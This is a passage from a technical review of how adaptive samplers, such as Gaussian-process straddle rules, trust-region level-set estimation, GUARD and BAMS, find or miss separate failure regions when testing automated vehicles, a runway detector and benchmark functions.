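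Clustering on a few stretches could be an early form of lock-in, but it is unlikely to cause harm on these functions. The one-parameter function crosses the threshold once. Lyu and colleagues altered the two-parameter function so that it always rises with one parameter, which rules out a failure region surrounded by passes. They also smoothed some bumps in the six-parameter boundary. A good error rate here mainly shows that a sampler can trace a boundary despite noise.

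One of their financial examples does have separate regions. The owner of an option on three assets must decide on each of several dates whether to exercise it or wait. Exercising is best when one asset is worth much more than the other two, so there are three exercise regions, one for each asset.

Lyu and colleagues judged the samplers by the option's average payoff over 25 runs. With the ordinary Gaussian process and the largest budget, the average payoff was 11.18 for whole-space look-ahead, 11.12 to 11.15 for the other adaptive rules, and 11.11 for an evenly spread design. These small differences suggest that no rule often missed a valuable region. But a region affects the average payoff only by how much it earns, so a sampler could miss part of a region that rarely matters and still score well. Each run also began with 30 spread-out tests, which may have hit all three regions before the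 adaptive stage.

### Several search regions at once

A whole-space score is harder to use with hundreds of parameters, because the reference points lie very far apart. *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores. Its algorithm, TRLSE, keeps 10 to 200 boxes called *trust regions*, each with its own Gaussian process. Another Gaussian process covers the whole test space.

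The boxes start around random tests. In each round, the algorithm then does the following:

1. It moves each box to the point inside it with a predicted result closest to the threshold.
2. It enlarges the box if the range of plausible results inside is roughly centred on the threshold, and shrinks it otherwise.
3. It discards any box that has shrunk below half its starting volume. A global straddle score, which covers everything outside the boxes, picks the location of the replacement.
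4. It runs one more test inside the boxes, at the point with the highest local straddle score.

The algorithm therefore uses the global score to choose a test only when it discards a box. If every box lies across the same known boundary and keeps its size, the algorithm creates no new boxes, and all further tests stay inside the existing ones. This would be lock-in, even if the global score were high in an unvisited area.

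The convergence proof doesn't exclude this case. It shows that the algorithm discards boxes whose plausible results all lie on one side of the threshold, and that accuracy outside the boxes improves as the total number of boxes created grows. A box that stays on a boundary doesn't add to that total.

Ngo and colleagues compared TRLSE with random sampling, an ordinary straddle sampler and HLSE, an earlier method based on a neural network. They used eight problems with 10 to 1,000 parameters and ran each method ten times. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most points above the threshold and wrongly includes few others.

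Averaged over each run, TRLSE had the highest F1 score on six of the eight problems. At the final test, it clearly led on five and tied with HLSE on a sixth. HLSE finished ahead on a ten-parameter problem, and the ordinary straddle rule finished ahead on a vehicle design problem with 124 parameters. The vehicle problem most resembles a search for rare failures, because only 3.3% of its test space lies above the threshold, compared with 20% in most of the others.

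On the two problems with 1,000 parameters, the straddle sampler found almost none of the points above the threshold, and HLSE ran out of memory. TRLSE still worked, but its final F1 score on one of them was about 0.42, when labelling every point as above the threshold would score 0.33.

Ngo and colleagues tested what the global score contributed by choosing locations for new boxes at random instead. This made no clear difference with 10 parameters but made performance much worse with 100. The location of new boxes therefore matters, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when the algorithm stops creating them, because both versions discard boxes by the same rule.

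A two-parameter example comes closer to showing an escape from lock-in. Between the eighth and ninth rounds, the algorithm discarded several boxes that were close to a boundary. Five of the replacements landed in the centre of the test space and found more boundary there. The model then identified 89% of the points above the threshold, up from 75%. Ngo and colleagues say some of the boxes were discarded prematurely, so the discovery depended partly on the algorithm discarding useful boxes. They don't say whether the central boundary belongs to a separate region or continues one that the boxes had already found.

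## Automated driving and runway detection

Several companies have applied boundary search to vehicles meant for real roads and runways. Most of the published studies measure the accuracy of the finished map or count the failures found, but neither measure directly shows whether the sampler missed a separate failure region. A few studies include figures detailed enough to work this out.

### One boundary at the end of a traffic jam

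In *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019) simulated a car approaching a traffic jam in a bend. The car braked when its radar detected the last vehicle in the queue. They varied the car's speed from 40 to 70 km/h, the last vehicle's speed from 5 to 20 km/h, and the width of the radar's field of view from 10 to 25 degrees. The simulator's output was whether the car collided.

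They ran 100 or 1,000 tests, placed at random or by Latin hypercube rather than adaptively. They fitted a Gaussian-process classifier to 90% of the tests and checked it on the other 10%. With 100 tests, the classifier correctly predicted all ten held-out scenarios under random placement and nine under Latin hypercube placement. Ten scenarios are a weak check, because a classifier that is wrong in a quarter of the test space would still get all ten right about 6% of the time.

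The distance between the two designs' estimated boundaries is a better indicator of accuracy. With 100 tests, the boundaries were up to 4.5 units apart, on axes that span 15 or 30 units. With 1,000 tests, the largest distance fell to 1.25 units.

The scenario had only one boundary, so the study can't show lock-in. The small designs could also have missed a second region. If such a region had filled 1% of the test space, 90 random tests would have had a 40% chance of missing it.

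In the thesis *Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for the Investigation of Critical Scenarios*, Batsch (2022) later added two adaptive strategies, one that models a chosen threshold accurately and one that covers the whole test space. Engineers could use the second to look for regions that the first has missed. Batsch also explored dividing the test space into parts and modeling each separately, which helps when the performance measure changes faster in some parts than in others.

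A related paper, *Scenario Optimisation and Sensitivity Analysis for Safe Automated Driving Using Gaussian Processes*, shifts the parameter ranges towards the most critical scenarios on the boundary. This could leave a second boundary outside the new ranges, where the sampler would miss it under any scoring rule.

### GUARD's map of passes, failures and unknowns

*Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) presents GUARD, a testing framework from the self-driving company Waabi. GUARD uses a Gaussian process to label a scenario as a pass if its chance of passing is at least 70%, as a failure if its chance of failing is at least 70%, and as unknown otherwise.

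GUARD runs its first 200 tests where the standard deviation is highest. It chooses the other 800 with the straddle rule and re-estimates the kernel parameters every 50 tests. It multiplies the standard deviation by 0.5, much less than the usual 1.96. In the constructed case, a sampler with this multiplier would never leave the known boundary. It would test an unvisited area only if the predicted chance of failure there were above 31%.

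The prior mean makes lock-in less likely than this suggests. GUARD measures performance as the smallest distance to another vehicle, with a pass threshold of 1 metre, and its formulas use a prior mean of zero. Far from every test, the model therefore predicts a result only 1 metre from the threshold, and the straddle score is $0.5s - 1$. If $s$ is 5 metres, the sampler leaves the known boundary once $c$ falls below 3 metres. But passing tests raise the predicted mean nearby, so a small failure region between those tests could still stay hidden.

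Tu and colleagues propose four metrics:

- *Coverage* is the share of the test space labelled as pass or fail. This differs from the share of boundaries with tests close by, so it appears below as the "labelled share".
- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracy on true passes and the accuracy on true failures, within the labelled part.
- *Error recall* is the same as sensitivity, except that failures labelled as unknown count as missed.
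- The *false positive rate* is the share of predicted passes that actually fail.

The experiments tested one motion planner in ten types of driving scenario, such as merges and cut-ins, with five parameters each. Every method had five runs of 1,000 tests per scenario type. The baseline methods all divide the test space into bins. Grid search tests a random selection of bins, and t-way testing tries every combination of values for any two or three parameters. HiddenGems applies level-set estimation to the bins, and conformal inference adjusts the bin sizes during testing.

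| Method | Labelled share | Balanced accuracy | Error recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 87.7% | 62.3% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Two-way testing | 92.2% | 60.3% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| Three-way testing | 92.4% | 59.7% | 22.5% | 20.9% |
| HiddenGems | 72.8% | 66.2% | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| Conformal inference | 89.6% | 61.8% | 16.6% | 23.8% |
| GUARD | 94.3% | 84.2% | 58.9% | 5.9% |

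GUARD clearly produced the best map. Much of its advantage probably comes from avoiding bins, since the other methods did well with one or two parameters, when their bins could be narrow.

These metrics would not reliably expose a missed boundary. Suppose 20% of the test space fails, and a separate failure region fills 0.5% of the space. If GUARD labelled that region as a pass, error recall would fall by 2.5 percentage points and the false positive rate would rise by about 0.6 points. Both changes are smaller than the metrics' standard deviations between runs, which were 5.3 and 3.1 points respectively, so they would be hard to notice.

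GUARD also failed to label 41% of the true failures as failures. Like sensitivity, this figure doesn't distinguish regions GUARD missed from regions whose boundaries it drew badly. Tu and colleagues approximated the truth by simulating a fine grid of scenarios, so they could have grouped neighbouring failures on that grid into regions and counted how many of those regions GUARD had tested.

Without the first 200 exploratory tests, error recall fell to 52.1% and its standard deviation rose to 8.8 points. This is consistent with the sampler depending more on which failures it finds first. But the exploratory tests also provide the data for the first kernel estimate, so a poorer estimate could have caused the drop.

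In each round, the sampler in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) picks a random scenario with a fixed probability, "to mitigate local convergence", and otherwise follows the straddle rule. The paper then encloses the predicted failures in a single convex shape, but recommends a separate shape for each cluster when failures are scattered. One shape around two distant regions would include all the passing scenarios between them.

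### Three rules for a runway detector

Moss and colleagues tested a neural network that locates the runway in camera images to help an autonomous aircraft land. They generated the images in a flight simulator, varying the approach angle from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. A test fails if the network doesn't detect the runway.

Each round of their method runs three tests, one from each of three rules. Let $w(x)$ be the operational likelihood, which describes how often a scenario should occur in real flights, and let $t$ be the round number. The exploration rule picks the scenario with the highest value of

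$$\sigma(x)\,w(x)^{1/\alpha t},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. The boundary refinement rule maximizes

$$\left[p(x)(1-p(x)) + 0.1\,\sigma(x)\right]w(x)^{1/\alpha t},$$

where $p(x)$ is the predicted chance of failure. The third rule draws a random scenario from the predicted failure regions and favours those with a high operational likelihood.

In the first two rules, the operational likelihood has less effect with each round. With $\alpha = 1$, a scenario a thousand times less likely than the most common one has 0.1% of the common one's weight in round 1, 50% in round 10 and 79% in round 30. The sampler therefore starts with the failures that matter most in practice and gives more weight to unlikely ones later. The third rule keeps the full weighting in every round.

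The fixed length-scale of about 0.90 also limits lock-in. On a test function where both parameters run from 0 to 10, scenarios 3 units apart have a correlation of only 4%, so tests along one boundary hardly reduce the uncertainty around a distant region. Because the length-scale is fixed, clustered tests can't lengthen it.

The full method did well on functions with several failure regions. On *Squares*, which has two square regions, the surrogate model was correct almost everywhere after 999 tests. The error in the failure probability was 0.7%, compared with 17 to 27% for tests placed evenly or at random. On *Mixture*, which has three regions, the model misclassified only 0.16% of the test space, so the method must have found all three unless one is tiny.

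For the runway detector, 571 of 999 tests failed. Sampling scenarios by their operational likelihood would have produced about six failures. The estimated failure probability settled at 0.58% after just over 400 tests, and the sampler found several separate failure regions.

The number of failure regions is unknown, but the 333 exploratory tests are unlikely to have missed a large one. If the tests were evenly spaced, they would be about 5% of each parameter's range apart. Moss and colleagues suggest adding parameters such as weather, roll angle and time of day. With six parameters, 333 tests would allow fewer than three values per parameter, so they would be much more likely to miss a region.

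### What refinement alone misses

Moss and colleagues also ran every combination of their rules on Squares five times, with 90 tests per run. They scored how well the tests were spread over the test space on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rules used | Tests that failed | Error in failure probability | Spread of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4% | 4.4% | 0.233 |
| Refinement | 41% | 93.7% | 0.056 |
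| Failure sampling | 71% | 21.7% | 0.066 |
| Exploration and refinement | 19% | 18.5% | 0.159 |
| Refinement and failure sampling | 44% | 24.8% | 0.087 |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 32% | 10.1% | 0.163 |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% | 0.138 |

Refinement alone had by far the largest error and the narrowest spread. Every combination that included exploration had a smaller error than any without it. Moss and colleagues conclude that refinement needs exploration to avoid concentrating on a single failure mode.

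The surrogate model built by refinement alone correctly predicted the outcome in 96.0% of the test space. That is only about one percentage point better than predicting a pass everywhere, because about 5% of the space fails. If all the surrogate's errors were missed failures, it missed roughly four-fifths of the failure volume.

Weighting by operational likelihood may explain why refinement explored so little. The model predicts a 50% chance of failure where it has no data, so before weighting, an untested area scores about 0.34, compared with 0.25 for a well-tested boundary. But with $\alpha = 1$, an untested area a thousand times less likely than the known boundary outscores it only from about round 23, and one a million times less likely only from about round 45.

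An average error of 94% means that some runs must have missed the likelier of the two regions or drawn the regions badly, because missing only the less likely region would cause an error below 50%. These results therefore don't prove that each run found one region and missed the other.

Exploration alone did almost as well as all three rules together, with an error of 4.4% compared with 3.6%. With only five runs, that difference could be due to chance. At this budget, exploration mattered most for estimating the failure probability, although it produced few failures for engineers to study.

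### A jump that hides a failure region

A poor model can make a sampler miss a region even when the scoring rule works. *An Active Learning Reliability Method for Systems with Partially Defined Performance Functions* (Sadeghi, Mueller and Redford, 2022) covers systems whose performance measure is sometimes undefined. For example, a car waiting at a T-junction may decide not to join the main road, so there is no meaningful distance to the traffic on it.

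The simple solution is to replace undefined results with a fixed passing value, but this creates a sudden jump in the performance measure. An alternative uses two Gaussian processes, one to predict whether the result is defined and one to predict its value. Both methods start with 12 tests and then apply uncertainty sampling to a finite list of scenarios.

The one-parameter test function is $\cos(8x)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, except between 0.215 and 0.6, where it is undefined. A scenario fails if the function's value is below zero, so there are two failure regions, one from 0.196 to 0.215 and one from 0.982 to 1. Each covers just under 2% of the test space.

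| Model | Estimated failure probability | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 3.7% | – |
| Fixed value for undefined results | 1.9% | 0.66 |
| Two Gaussian processes | 3.6% | 1.00 |

A model that maps one region perfectly and misses the other would have an F1 score of 0.66 or 0.67. The first model's score barely varied over five runs, so it almost certainly missed a region every time. The sampler stopped early instead of continuing to refine the known boundary, because it overestimated its classification accuracy. Uncertainty sampling with two Gaussian processes found both regions.

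In the T-junction example, the fixed value made the estimated length-scale extremely short. The estimated failure probability was still close to the true 3.8%, but the F1 score was much lower than with the two-part model. Engineers who checked only the failure probability would not have noticed that the model predicted failures in the wrong place.

### Ten times as many failures in real driving data

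In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) searched a Waymo dataset of 44,911 short segments of recorded driving, each with 32 simulated continuations. They counted a segment as a failure if its time-to-collision score fell below a threshold, which they set so that 1% of segments, about 449, would fail.

The BAMS method describes each segment with 12 numbers and fits a Gaussian process to the simulated results. It can run all 32 continuations of a segment or only five. Running five takes less computation but gives a noisier result. The first stage has a budget equal to 50 full simulations and uses the equivalent of 20 on an initial random batch. In the second stage, the fitted model guides the choice of about 2,246 segments for full simulation.

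The table shows how many of the 449 failures each method found in the second stage. The counts are calculated from the reported shares.

| Method | Share of failures found | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 4.8% | 22 |
| Importance sampling with a difficulty score | 5.1% | 23 |
| Cross-entropy method | 9.6% | 43 |
| Gaussian process, random tests | 36.8% | 165 |
| Gaussian process, adaptive tests | 38.8% | 174 |
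| Gaussian process, random tests, both kinds of simulation | 46.0% | 207 |
| BAMS | 51.1% | 229 |

This is the basis for the claim that BAMS finds ten times as many issues as Monte Carlo or importance sampling. Most of the gain comes from the surrogate model and the shorter simulations. Choosing the first-stage tests adaptively raised the share from 46.0% to 51.1%, and from 36.8% to 38.8% when only full simulations were used.

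The count is also of failing segments, not distinct failure regions. Many of the 229 segments could show the same problem, such as late braking at busy junctions, and the 220 missed segments could include entire failure regions. Sinha and colleagues display five varied segments from the tests BAMS selected, with pedestrians, cyclists and busy intersections among them. A comparison method's five segments differ mainly in road type. These examples suggest that BAMS selected more varied tests, but five segments are too few to show how many regions either method found.

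The scoring rule partly protects against lock-in. It is a form of stepwise uncertainty reduction that uses all 44,911 segments as reference points, so it covers every region in the data, whereas the smaller sets of points in the reliability benchmarks could miss one. However, a region with only five segments would contribute very little to the total.

The cross-entropy method shows stronger signs of lock-in. It repeatedly moves a single bell-shaped sampling distribution towards the most dangerous results. By the last batch, the average time-to-collision score had dropped from 6.6 to 2.2, so the sampled segments were much more dangerous, yet the method found under 10% of all failures. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the distribution collapsing onto some of the failure regions. A single bell-shaped distribution can't concentrate on two distant regions without also sampling the space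 between them.

Another test of BAMS used an artificial problem with two diamond-shaped failure regions of equal size. The first stage had a budget of only 20 full simulations. BAMS found every failure in the second stage, so it must have found both regions. The version that used only full simulations found 91.7% of failures on average over ten runs. A run that missed one region could find only about 50%, so at most one of the ten runs can have missed one. The problem is fairly easy, though, because the performance measure falls steadily towards the nearest diamond from anywhere in the test space.

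### How recent studies measure variety

Recent studies pay more attention to whether failures differ from one another. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, warn that a search focused only on likely failures may produce duplicates. Their method uses a stand-in that is easier to run than the real system, such as a simulator, and corrects the stand-in's predictions with a limited number of tests on the real system.

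To add variety, the method groups earlier tests into clusters and favours scenarios that lie between clusters or far from all of them. It keeps those with a high predicted risk, sorts them into new clusters, and tests the scenario closest to the centre of each. Across driving, robot manipulation and walking-robot tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as the competing methods. The failures it found were also the most diverse, as measured by the distances between pairs.

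Average pairwise distance can be a misleading substitute for counting failure regions. If a sampler finds ten failures in one long region, five at each end, and the ends are 1 unit apart, the average distance between pairs is about 0.56. If another sampler finds ten failures in three small regions, each 0.5 units from the others, the average is at most about 0.37, so the sampler that found only one region scores higher.

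*SimFusion* (2026) comes closer to a count by measuring *failure coverage*, along with entropy, which reflects how evenly the failures are distributed. It combines driving simulations that need little compute with more detailed ones. Its coverage averages 94% and its entropy 0.45, and in most cases it finds more varied failures than the other methods. For one driving system, FrenetiX, coverage is lower (88%) but entropy is higher (0.58).

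High coverage with moderate entropy suggests that the search reaches many kinds of failure but finds some much more often than others. If an entropy of 1 means an even distribution, a value of 0.45 would fit ten kinds of failure where one accounts for about 77% of the results. Coverage is measured against a list of known failures, so missing a region that no search has found doesn't lower the score.

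Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, group failures after the search. They tested the software of a commercial self-driving truck with two methods. One uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely sensor errors that lead to a collision, and the other trains a generative model to produce varied failures. Both found collisions during merges and cut-ins where Monte Carlo simulation found none.

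They then used principal component analysis, which finds the main ways the failures differ, to group the collisions into common modes and identify the moments that most affected the outcome. This can show engineers that hundreds of collisions share one cause, but finding a mode that is missing from the results would still require more tests elsewhere.
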